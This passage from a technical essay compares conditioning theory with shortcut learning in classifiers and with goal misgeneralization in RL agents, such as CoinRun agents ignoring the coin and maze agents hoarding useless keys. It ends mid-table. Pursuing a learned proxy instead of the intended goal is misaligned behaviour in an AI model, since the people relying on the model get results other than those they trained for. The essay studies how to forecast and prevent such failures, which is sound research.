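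Both values tend to have the same sign as the label. They match it more often when $\mu$ is larger, so $\mu$ sets a feature's predictivity. A $\mu$ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and 1.04 gives 0.85. $\sigma_{sc}$ is the correlation between the two features within a class, which was 0.6 in the main experiments.

The network never receives these two values directly. It receives 100 numbers,

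$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions. The factor $\alpha$ is the feature's amplification, and raising it stands for enlarging or replicating the feature. A second way to change availability is nesting, which passes a feature through one or more random network layers before adding it to the input. The more layers there are, the more work the classifier must do to recover the feature.

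To measure what a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues test it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two values. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's answer (+1 or −1) for combination $i$ and $n$ is the number of combinations, then its reliance on the shortcut is equivalent to

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|.$$

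A network that follows only the shortcut scores about 1, one that follows only the core feature scores about −1, and one that weighs them equally scores 0. Some reliance on a shortcut is reasonable if it carries real information, so the final score subtracts the reliance of the best possible classifier:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

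If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut has 0.85, for example, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. A network that weighted them equally would have a positive bias.

The main experiment used an eight-layer ReLU network trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive than the other feature. Networks also favoured features that were less deeply nested and so took fewer steps to recover.

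Hermann and colleagues next varied the network while holding the data fixed, with a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification 64 times that of the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased, as the training account predicts. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than linear networks, which were nearly unbiased, and a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce this difference.

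#### Why linear networks are different

Conditioning theory predicts the result for linear networks. The features often disagreed, so long training in the Rescorla–Wagner model should lead to the least-squares weights. Even an amplification of 64, which corresponds to a salience about 4,000 times as large, should make no difference in the end. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error and computed their optimal classifier by a least-squares method, so a fully trained linear network should match it almost by definition. Any small remaining bias could mean that training stopped too early.

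The prediction failed for networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. They saw the same disagreements between the features but still relied too heavily on the more available one. Hermann and colleagues' theoretical argument suggests a more lasting cause than too little training, although 100 passes through the data may have been too few, since the Rescorla–Wagner model allows salience to override validity early in training.

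The argument uses the neural tangent kernel. When a network is very wide, training it is approximately the same as fitting the data with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and the kernel is that measure. Hermann and colleagues worked out what function the network ends up with and how sensitive that function is to rescaling each feature. In a linear network, the function is equally sensitive to both features, however much one amplifies either of them. In a ReLU network, the difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as

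$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the amplification of feature $i$. The network should therefore depend more on whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and $\mu$.

This formula shows how much more available a shortcut must be to make up for lower predictivity. Against a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 should dominate once its amplification is more than 1.24 times the core feature's. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.6 would need about five times the core feature's amplification. Few other results give forecasters such definite predictions, but this one rests on several approximations. The proof covers two-layer networks, replaces the true kernel with a simpler curve, and assumes that each feature varies little within a class. The two sensitivities also first differ in the ninth derivative, so the formula gives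 the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

#### Size in images

The most useful experiment for comparing the theories used pictures of a circle and a square. The circle's colour was the shortcut feature and the square's colour was the core feature. Hermann and colleagues varied the circle's size from 400 pixels to five times that. When the two colours were equally predictive, ResNet-18, an image network, relied more on the circle as it got larger. When the circle was four times its original size, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

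Accounts based on salience or gradients predict this change, but an account based only on description length predicts no change. An account based on counting functions could explain the change only if rules that depend on large objects are more common in random networks, in which case what counts as "simple" would depend on object size.

The same experiment shows a weakness in using probes to measure salience. A linear probe could read both features perfectly from the raw 100-number inputs at any amplification, because the two directions are distinct and there is no other noise. Its accuracy would therefore not reflect the difference in amplification, which decided the outcome. A probe on the upper layers of an untrained network might pick up some of that difference, but learning speed should reflect it more directly, since a larger input produces larger updates.

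Measuring learning speed is also a problem when the features in the data differ in predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the true label. The paper also tested bird photographs with two shortcuts, one that the network learned faster than the true label and one that it learned more slowly at first, and the measure could not detect the slower one. Training a fresh copy of the network on each feature alone, at equal predictivity, would avoid the first problem, but the experimenter would still have to think of the slower shortcut.

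Hermann and colleagues also used photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The type of bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background, or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird. These changes don't isolate a single factor as well as the circle experiment did, because a larger bird also leaves less background. They still show that size and colour affect which feature the network uses in realistic images.

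### Which feature the network learned first

Networks usually learn easy features first, so the experiments so far can't separate the effect of ease from the effect of learning order. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, separated the two by training on the hard feature first. Their networks had one output for an easy feature (the value of a single bit) and another for a hard feature (whether the sum of four other bits was odd). The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

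The easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Lampinen and colleagues then counted any activity that depended on the hard feature's four bits, in case the network represented the parts of the computation more strongly than the answer. By that measure, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. Training order therefore explained part of the easy feature's dominance, and the rest arose because a network can compute a hard feature in many different ways.

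This was not a test of blocking, because each feature had its own output and its own error. Learning one feature therefore could not reduce the error available for learning the other. The result is interesting because order had a lasting effect on the network even without this competition.

The mark could matter in later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of such networks to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers used the two features about equally when both were weak predictors, but favoured the easy one when both were strong. A shared error would produce this pattern, because a strong predictor that is easy to read leaves little error for the other feature to reduce, while two weak predictors always leave some. This supports measuring salience on copies that share the network's previous training.

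How strongly a network represents a feature is also an imperfect measure. Networks with residual connections, which let information skip layers, learned colour fastest, but more of their activity represented shape. This balance reversed in a task with several objects per image. In simple networks, combining the Adam optimizer with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) gave the hard feature a slight advantage by the end of training. In the 2020 competition between redundant features, colour also beat shape in a ResNet, so learning speed would probably have been a better predictor than representation strength.

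### What more data changes

The 32-bit experiment used only 256 training examples, which may explain why an easy feature with 80% predictivity beat a hard one with 90%. In Marty and colleagues' compression account, a rule that is right 80% of the time needs about 0.72 bits of correction per example, and one that is right 90% of the time needs about 0.47. Over 256 examples, the more reliable rule saves 65 bits, so the easy rule should win if it is at least 65 bits shorter to describe. Over 80,000 examples, the saving grows to about 20,000 bits, and the more reliable rule should win by a wide margin.

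An experiment by Paren supports this. One feature was a parity rule over eight bits that was right 85% of the time. The other used six to twelve bits and was right 50% to 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 training examples, both transformers and plain networks always used the more reliable feature, provided that the transformers trained for longer on larger data sets. The preference for easy but less reliable features found in earlier work was therefore partly due to small data sets.

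More data may not always be enough. Shah and colleagues gave their networks enough examples to learn the complex features perfectly in isolation, but the networks still relied on the noisy simple feature. Shah and colleagues used plain gradient descent and a linear simple feature, while Paren used Adam and only parity features, and these differences could matter.

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) trained networks on photographs from ten classes and varied how often an added shortcut matched the label. When the shortcut always matched, accuracy on clean photographs was 10.2%, about chance. Accuracy rose to 58.5% when the correlation was 0.95, and to 78.2% when it was 0.5. A few exceptions therefore made a large difference, as the Rescorla–Wagner model and the simplicity accounts both predict. But the networks trained at 0.95 still relied heavily on the shortcut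 after 200 passes through the data. How far they abandoned it depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Networks with too little weight decay kept using the shortcut, and those with too much learned poorly in general.

### Irrelevant inputs and the choice of optimizer

Paren also trained networks on six features at once. Five were weak, with a predictivity of 60%, and the sixth was always right. With 8,000 examples, either type of network could learn a parity feature of up to 16 bits when it was the only feature. When the weak features were present, with four or six bits each, both types struggled to learn the reliable feature once it had ten bits, even with ten times as many training steps. This looks like overshadowing again.

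If cue competition were the cause, however, easier competing features should interfere more, but weak features of only two bits interfered least. With those, the networks failed only when the reliable feature had 14 bits. Longer weak features may interfere more because they add input bits that the network can use to memorize individual examples. The problem would then be the amount of uninformative input rather than competition from other predictors.

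Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, tested the effect of uninformative input more directly. In one task, the label depended on the product of two signals, and the pair differed across three types of example. The rarest type made up 10% of the data. Most of the 3,124 inputs were random background. Zhang and Liu trained one set of networks normally. In another set, they kept the background but froze its weights at their random starting values.

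Accuracy on the rarest type rose from 55.6% to 84.9% with standard gradient descent with momentum, from 56.0% to 88.6% with Adam, and from 67.6% to 84.4% with Muon, a newer optimizer. In a second task, where all three had performed at chance on the hardest examples, holding the weights attached to irrelevant inputs fixed raised accuracy to about 70%. Removing those inputs only after training didn't help, so they had interfered with learning itself.

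Neither cue validity nor salience obviously explains this. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a cue unrelated to the outcome ends with a strength of about zero and doesn't weaken the other cues in the long run. But in a finite data set with thousands of random inputs, some will match the labels by chance. A network can reduce its training error by fitting those chance matches without learning the real rule. Zhang and Liu list this as an opportunity for memorization but leave the exact mechanism open. Anyone forecasting a proxy should therefore give the fresh copies used to measure learning speed the same irrelevant inputs as the final network.

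Zhang and Liu also tested a strong cue against 17 faint signals whose majority vote determined the label. The strong cue agreed with the label about 90% of the time in training but only half the time in the test. They compared this with training without the cue.

| Optimizer | Test accuracy, trained without cue | Test accuracy, trained with cue | Accuracy when cue is right | Accuracy when cue is wrong |
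|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 80.4% | 67.2% | 98.2% | 35.7% |
| Adam | 79.8% | 67.5% | 96.2% | 38.3% |
| Muon | 79.9% | 62.2% | 99.0% | 24.7% |

The networks could learn the 17 signals about equally well with any of the three optimizers, but they used those signals less when the cue was present, most of all with Muon. Some reliance on the cue is reasonable, since it was a good predictor in training, and unlike Hermann and colleagues' score, this comparison doesn't subtract an optimal amount of reliance. The difference between optimizers is still informative because all three trained on the same data from the same starting weights.

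The optimizers ranked differently in the task with pairs of signals, which also contained a misleading cue. Reversing that cue changed 7.2% of the answers with Muon, 8.5% with momentum and 10.3% with Adam, so Muon does not always make networks more prone to shortcuts. The reason for the different ranking is unclear, because the cue agreed with the label only about 65% of the time in training and the tasks differed in other ways. But changing the optimizer does alter how much a network relies on a cue, so salience must depend on the optimizer as well as on the cue and the network.

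## Reinforcement learning agents that pursued a proxy

Three studies trained reinforcement learning agents in settings where several features were correlated with reward, then separated those features. None was designed to test conditioning theory, so interpreting their results in terms of salience, redundancy and predictive validity goes beyond the papers' own claims.

### CoinRun, cheese and keys

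CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this as its example of goal misgeneralization.

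During training, the coin, the end wall and the rightward direction each had a predictive validity of 1, so they were fully redundant. The coin was probably less salient than the tall wall, so conditioning theory can explain why the agent didn't learn to pursue it. But "move right" is also a very simple rule, so the simplicity account explains the result equally well.

The coin still had some influence on the agents. An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than this estimate, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level. This resembles ordinary overshadowing more than the complete reliance on one feature that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found in classifiers.

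Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Random placement lowered the predictive validity of the right-hand end, while the coin's stayed at 1. Conditioning theory and the simplicity account both predict an improvement, since an agent that kept to "move right" would have to memorize about 2,000 exceptions.

In a maze game, the proxy was harder to remove. The agent, a mouse, trained with cheese always in the upper right corner, and it went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze. But agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which Langosco and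 colleagues found somewhat surprising.

A possible reason is that the agent lost little reward by following the proxy. An agent that heads for the corner and turns towards the cheese only when it gets close still collects the cheese, a few steps late. Langosco and colleagues discounted rewards by 0.1% per step, so a ten-step detour reduces the reward by about 1%. By contrast, a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets nothing. In the animal experiments, too, a misleading cue brought no outcome, which produced a large prediction error. Forecasting how quickly an agent will abandon a proxy therefore requires knowing how common the separating levels are and how much reward the agent loses in each by following the proxy.

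In the third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened in a maze, and opening a chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

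Keys predicted reward better than chests did in training, even though only chests brought reward. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, for example, every key can lead to a reward, but the agent can open only half of the chests. Keys became the worse predictor only when the test reversed the proportions. Keys also come before chests on the way to a reward, so timing may have favored them too. A feature's validity as a cue thus depends on how scarce the other things in the environment are, which a designer who thinks only about which events are rewarded could easily overlook.

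### Different proxies in one agent

The agents in these experiments had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward, both on top of a shared image-processing network. Training used the critic's predictions to judge whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected.

In CoinRun, the actor and the critic learned different proxies. The critic's predictions depended strongly on the end wall and only occasionally on the coin, while the actor had learned to move right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right in all 114 tests, so it had not been pursuing the wall.

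The actor and the critic probably learned different proxies because they had different tasks. Moving right was nearly always correct in training, so the actor didn't need information about where the reward was. The critic had to predict how soon the reward would come, and the wall was a good sign that the reward was near.

This complicates using an agent's reward predictions to measure how strongly it has learned about each feature. In CoinRun, someone forecasting from those predictions would have picked the wall as the proxy and been wrong about what the agent did once it could pass through the wall. A conditioning model may need separate associative strengths for predicting reward and for choosing actions.

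### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also tested two visual features of a single object. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at random places in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The test closely resembles the choice between a red diamond and a blue cross, and the result suggests that colour is more salient than shape.

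In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a problem with this comparison. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of large mazes, this made the line completely invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. If the agent couldn't see the line in half of the tests and always took the gem in those, it would have needed to choose the gem in only 78% of the others to reach 89% overall. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the original figure probably overstates the preference for colour.

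Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that the agent could always see. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Each agent then faced 1,000 test mazes. Because agents stepped on the other object by accident about 20% of the time, choosing one object in 80% of tests counted as a full preference.

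Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. Changing the line's colour apparently turned a preference for colour into a preference for shape.

The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object has high values in the red and green channels and zeros in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone. An agent that uses the red channel can see a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes to the gem. With the green channel, it can see both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that much of the apparent choice between colour and shape came from an arbitrary choice between colour channels.

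Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation on 100 new agents trained against black backgrounds. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because they use the green grid, where the red line doesn't appear. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, a weaker relationship than the researchers had expected.

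Shape may explain some of the rest. Many agents chose the green line over the yellow gem, although the two are equally bright in the green grid. An agent that used only that grid and ignored shape should have no preference between them.

The main lesson for conditioning theory is to list the cues as they appear in the agent's input. A person would see two cues in a yellow line, colour and shape, but the agent's input contained at least three, because red and green were separate and fully redundant. A model that gave "yellow" a single salience could not have predicted that many agents would prefer the yellow gem to a red line but prefer a green line to the yellow gem.

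The effect of a line's colour also depended on the background. Against the game's textured backgrounds, agents were much more likely to choose a line over the gem if the line was green than if it was red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed this to the textures, whose colours were not evenly distributed among the three channels. On black backgrounds, the results for red and green were much more similar. A channel's salience thus seems to depend on its contrast with the surroundings, as a cue's salience does for animals.

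### When the same training gives different goals

When the agents trained on black backgrounds had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Reynolds's two pigeons had likewise settled on different cues after the same training.

Some agents were indifferent between red and green, but others clearly preferred one colour. The basic Rescorla–Wagner model doesn't predict this split. If the two colours are equally salient and both start at zero, every agent should end with a strength of 0.5 for each and be indifferent.

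Gradient theories offer an explanation, because hidden layers can preserve or enlarge small random differences. Suppose that red and green are equally strong and run through separate parts of a network, but that their random starting scores are 0.01 and 0.02. The growth equation from Tachet des Combes and colleagues gives these scores when the total reaches 4:

| Hidden layers | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
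| None | 1.995 | 2.005 |
| One | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Two | 0.24 | 3.76 |

A head start hardly matters in a network without hidden layers, but with two hidden layers a lead of two to one grows to about fifteen to one. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents share most of their network between features. Still, the calculation suggests that the seed should matter most when two cues are about equally salient, and much less when one is far more salient. An experimenter could test this by gradually dimming the red channel and measuring how much the agents' preferences vary between seeds.

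A designer who doesn't know the seed can only forecast a rate, such as "about half of the agents will prefer green", and testing that forecast takes many training runs. With 100 agents and a true rate of 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by about five percentage points. The 102 tests by Langosco and colleagues measured how consistently an agent behaved across mazes, so they provide little evidence of how often training produces such an agent.

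A designer who knows the seed might do better by measuring learning speed on copies with the same starting weights. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not try this. In their experiments, the seed also changed the training mazes, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from the starting weights. Testing a trained agent on one pair of objects also helps predict its choices on other pairs, as the 56% figure shows, but this can only be done after training.

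Rare behaviour is even harder to forecast. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and gave each agent 11 choices between two objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. Another strongly favoured purple lines, but when both lines had a single-channel colour, it did worse than an agent that moved at random. If a behaviour occurs once in 512 runs, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in 100 runs. It would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

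Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization because red appears in only one channel. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. This split has not yet been explained. Both objects are fully bright in the red channel, so an agent that used only that channel should have been indifferent. The agents must have differed in something else, such as how they responded to shape or to the unfamiliar green component of the yellow line.

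### How many separating levels are enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that separate the proxy from the true goal, from 0.001% to 10%. In conditioning terms, they varied the relative validity of the two cues, since each of these levels makes the proxy a slightly worse predictor than the goal. The relative validity experiment with rats and rabbits had shown that how well one cue predicts compared with another affects what animals learn.

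They used three grid mazes, two of them close to those of Langosco and colleagues:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The proxy is to go to the top left corner. In separating levels, the cheese can be anywhere.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese and the dish are at the same random place, except in separating levels. Reaching either ends the episode, but only the cheese brings reward.
- **Keys and chests.** Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

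The standard training method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed mixture. The alternatives choose levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret in separating levels, so these methods should select more of them. One method, prioritized level replay, stores high-regret levels and trains the agent on them again. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran both methods with exact regret, which they could calculate because the mazes were small, and with an estimate based on the highest reward the agent had earned in each level.

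The table gives the share of separating levels at which agents pursued the true goal.

| Environment | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | 1% with every method, and 0.001% with ACCEL and exact regret |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | 0.001% with ACCEL and exact regret |
| Keys and chests | about 10% | 0.001% with ACCEL and exact regret; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization |

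Prioritized replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. ACCEL with estimated regret did badly in keys and chests. Agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in the separating levels, so the regret estimates for those levels were too low.

Below these thresholds, the agents were following a proxy. They still did well in ordinary levels, and in separating levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. Because the results are averages over several seeds, an intermediate average could mean that every agent partly switched to the true goal, or that some switched completely and others not at all.

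The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts that an agent will eventually pursue the true goal if the share of separating levels is above zero, but that this will take about ten times as long if the share is ten times smaller. Longer training runs with the dish are consistent with this. When 0.1% of levels were separating, agents trained with domain randomization gradually switched to the cheese after 200 million steps. At lower shares, training for up to 1,500 million steps brought diminishing returns. But if a share of 0.1% takes a little over 200 million steps, a share of 0.01% should take over 2,000 million, so even the longest run may have been too short.

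The model doesn't explain why the corner proxy needed ten times as many separating levels as the dish. This is probably partly because the corner agents had more to learn. Ordinary levels already taught the dish agents to reach objects anywhere in the maze, so they only had to learn which object to follow, while the corner agents could learn to go anywhere other than the corner only from the separating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each condition with the cheese in 122 positions. As the share of separating levels rose, the agents did well in more of these positions, though some still did poorly in certain ones. The thresholds therefore reflect how quickly agents learn a skill as well as which cue they prefer.

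The regret-based methods usually raised the share of separating levels well above that in the original mixture, so the original share is a poor measure of validity for agents trained with them. A forecast should use the levels that the agent trained on. In one variant, ACCEL could turn ordinary levels into separating ones, and it prevented the failure even when the original mixture contained no separating levels.

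### Repeating the proxy

The dish experiment also included the most direct test of replication in these studies. The agent's input was a stack of grids. One grid showed where the cheese was, and six identical grids showed the dish, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted to encourage the agent to follow the dish. In a follow-up experiment, they varied the number of dish grids.

The dish and the cheese were equally easy to detect when each had one grid, and all the training methods were fairly robust even when few levels separated the two. Adding dish grids made agents trained with domain randomization significantly more likely to follow the dish. Agents trained with regret-based methods changed little, because those methods kept finding the levels that separated the dish from the cheese.

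The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts this. If every grid is equally salient, one dish grid and one cheese grid each end with half of the associative strength, and even a few levels that separate the dish from the cheese can make the cheese the stronger cue. Six dish grids together take 86% of the strength, and the separating levels must first undo that lead. Gradient starvation predicts an effect in the same direction. A theory based only on description length predicts little or no change, since repeating the dish in six identical grids doesn't make "go to the dish" a simpler rule.

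None of these experiments tested blocking, because the agents encountered the competing cues together from the start of training. Brown and Young did train agents on one goal object and then another, and fitted a model to the resulting preferences.

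## A conditioning-style model tested on maze agents

Training an agent on red diamonds and then on red crosses is close to a blocking experiment. By the time crosses appear, the agent has already learned something about redness, which still leads to reward. If agents learned as Kamin's rats did, this agent would learn less about the cross shape than one trained on red crosses from the start. Brown and Young trained agents on sequences like this and fitted the results with a model that, as they note, closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Their study is the most direct test of conditioning theory among the studies of artificial agents described here.

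### The agents and their choices

Each cell of a maze has a 20% chance of being a wall, and the program discards any maze with an empty cell that the agent can't reach. The agent receives the maze as a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels, with 16 × 16 pixels per cell. Its network has 4.8 million parameters, with three layers that scan the image through small filters and separate outputs for choosing moves and predicting reward.

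The training goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The colour green and two more shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond, appeared only in tests. Red, blue and green each used a single colour channel, which avoids the ambiguity that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in yellow objects. Black was also the colour of the walls.

Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession. In some cases the training mazes also contained a distractor, an object other than the goal. Each of the 298 agents had its own training sequence and a single random seed. Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of objects, which gave about 82,000 sets of choice frequencies.

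To summarize an agent's choices, they gave each object a score on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose A over B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

The agent takes the higher-scoring object about 76% of the time when the lead is 200 points, and about 91% of the time when it is 400. Reaching neither object has a fixed score of zero, so the agent usually ignores an object with a negative score.

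A single list of scores can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To test whether these scores described the agents' preferences, Brown and Young computed each agent's scores from three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time. Most of an agent's 276 preferences can therefore be predicted from 24 numbers, but this test doesn't show whether those numbers could have been predicted from the agent's training.

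### Salience, persistence and inhibition

Agents trained on a single goal weighted its colour and shape unequally. One trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Averaged over all single-goal agents, shape influenced preferences more than colour did. The cross had the most influence of any feature and black had the least. Agents trained on black goals relied on shape instead, possibly because black objects hardly stand out from black walls.

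Langosco and colleagues found the reverse, an advantage for colour over shape, with a yellow gem and a red line. The advantage of shape also counts against the guess that colour is the simpler rule because a single pixel reveals it. Brown and Young attribute their result to the built-in biases of convolutional networks. The first-layer filters in their network are 8 pixels wide, half the width of a cell, so the strokes of a cross may be about as easy to detect as its colour.

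Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had also come to prefer crosses. Across all two-stage agents without distractors, features that had appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in agents that had trained on some other feature instead. The second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so the agent was never penalized for going to one, which makes this persistence less surprising.

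The effect closest to blocking appeared when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses ended up with a stronger preference for red and a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on red crosses alone. On average, too, the shared feature gained, and the second goal's new feature scored much lower than it did when the two goals had nothing in common.

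Networks often become worse at learning anything new as training goes on, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Brown and Young mention it as a possible contributor, but that comparison helps to rule it out as the only cause. If it were the only cause, the first stage should have hurt learning about crosses just as much when the agent had trained on blue diamonds as when it had trained on red ones.

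The learning curves also fit the model. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some sequences it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature the agent was already following. On the Rescorla–Wagner account, such an agent has little prediction error left to learn from.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young call their model latent policy gradients. It ignores walls, moves and the network itself, and represents an agent by ten numbers, $\boldsymbol{w}$, the latent variables. These start at the same value for every agent and change with each stage of training. An object is a list $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ with a 1 for each of the ten colours and shapes that it has and a 0 for the others. Its value to the agent is

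$$v = \boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot S\boldsymbol{w},$$

where $S$ is a ten-by-ten table called the saliency matrix, which is the same for all agents. With two objects in the maze, the agent reaches object $a$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. If the maze contains only the goal, as in most of what follows, the probability is $\sigma(v) = e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$.

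The model then simulates training. If $\pi$ is the probability of reaching the goal, the simulated agent climbs the slope of

$$J = \pi + \tau\,h(\pi), \qquad h(\pi) = -\pi\log\pi-(1-\pi)\log(1-\pi).$$

The first term is the reward. The second is a bonus for being unpredictable, with a weight $\tau$, and it stops the agent's preference from growing without limit. The slope is the product of three simpler ones. $J$ changes with $\pi$ at the rate $1-\tau v$, $\pi$ changes with $v$ at the rate $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, and $v$ changes with $\boldsymbol{w}$ at the rate $S^T\boldsymbol{\phi}$. This gives

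$$\nabla_{\boldsymbol{w}} J = (1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,S^T\boldsymbol{\phi}.$$

Learning stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. Until then every step points in the same direction, $S^T\boldsymbol{\phi}$, so there is no need to follow the steps one by one. If a stage of training starts at $\boldsymbol{w}_0$, it ends at

$$\boldsymbol{w} = \boldsymbol{w}_0 + \frac{1/\tau-\boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot S\boldsymbol{w}_0}{\lVert S^T\boldsymbol{\phi}\rVert^2}\;S^T\boldsymbol{\phi}.$$

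Many settings of $\boldsymbol{w}$ would give the goal its target value, and training projects the agent's current $\boldsymbol{w}$ onto the nearest of them. A second stage does the same, starting from where the first ended, so old preferences survive unless the new goal requires a change.

With a distractor in the maze, the direction of the update becomes

$$S^T\big[\pi_0\,\boldsymbol{\phi}_g+\pi_d\,(\boldsymbol{\phi}_g-\boldsymbol{\phi}_d)\big],$$

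where $g$ is the goal, $d$ the distractor, $\pi_d$ the probability of reaching the distractor and $\pi_0$ the probability of reaching neither object. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor a red diamond. Redness cancels out of the second term, so only the first one raises its value, whereas both terms raise the value of the cross shape. This is how the model would handle a cue that fails to distinguish the right object from the wrong one.

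Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters: 55 entries of $S$, the weight $\tau$ and the common starting value of the latent variables. They simulated every agent's training, compared the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the mismatch. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the target value is about 1.43. At that value the simulated agent reaches its training goal in 81% of mazes, which seems low for an agent that has finished training.

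### Translation into the Rescorla–Wagner rule

Multiplying the gradient by $S$ gives the change in the value of each feature $i$:

$$\Delta v_i \;\propto\; \big[SS^T\boldsymbol{\phi}\big]_i\;\cdot\;\tau\,\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\;\cdot\;\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}-v\Big).$$

The last bracket is a shared prediction error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and the other terms correspond too.

| Rescorla–Wagner | Latent policy gradients |
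|---|---|
| Strength of a cue, $V_i$ | Value of a feature, $v_i = (S\boldsymbol{w})_i$ |
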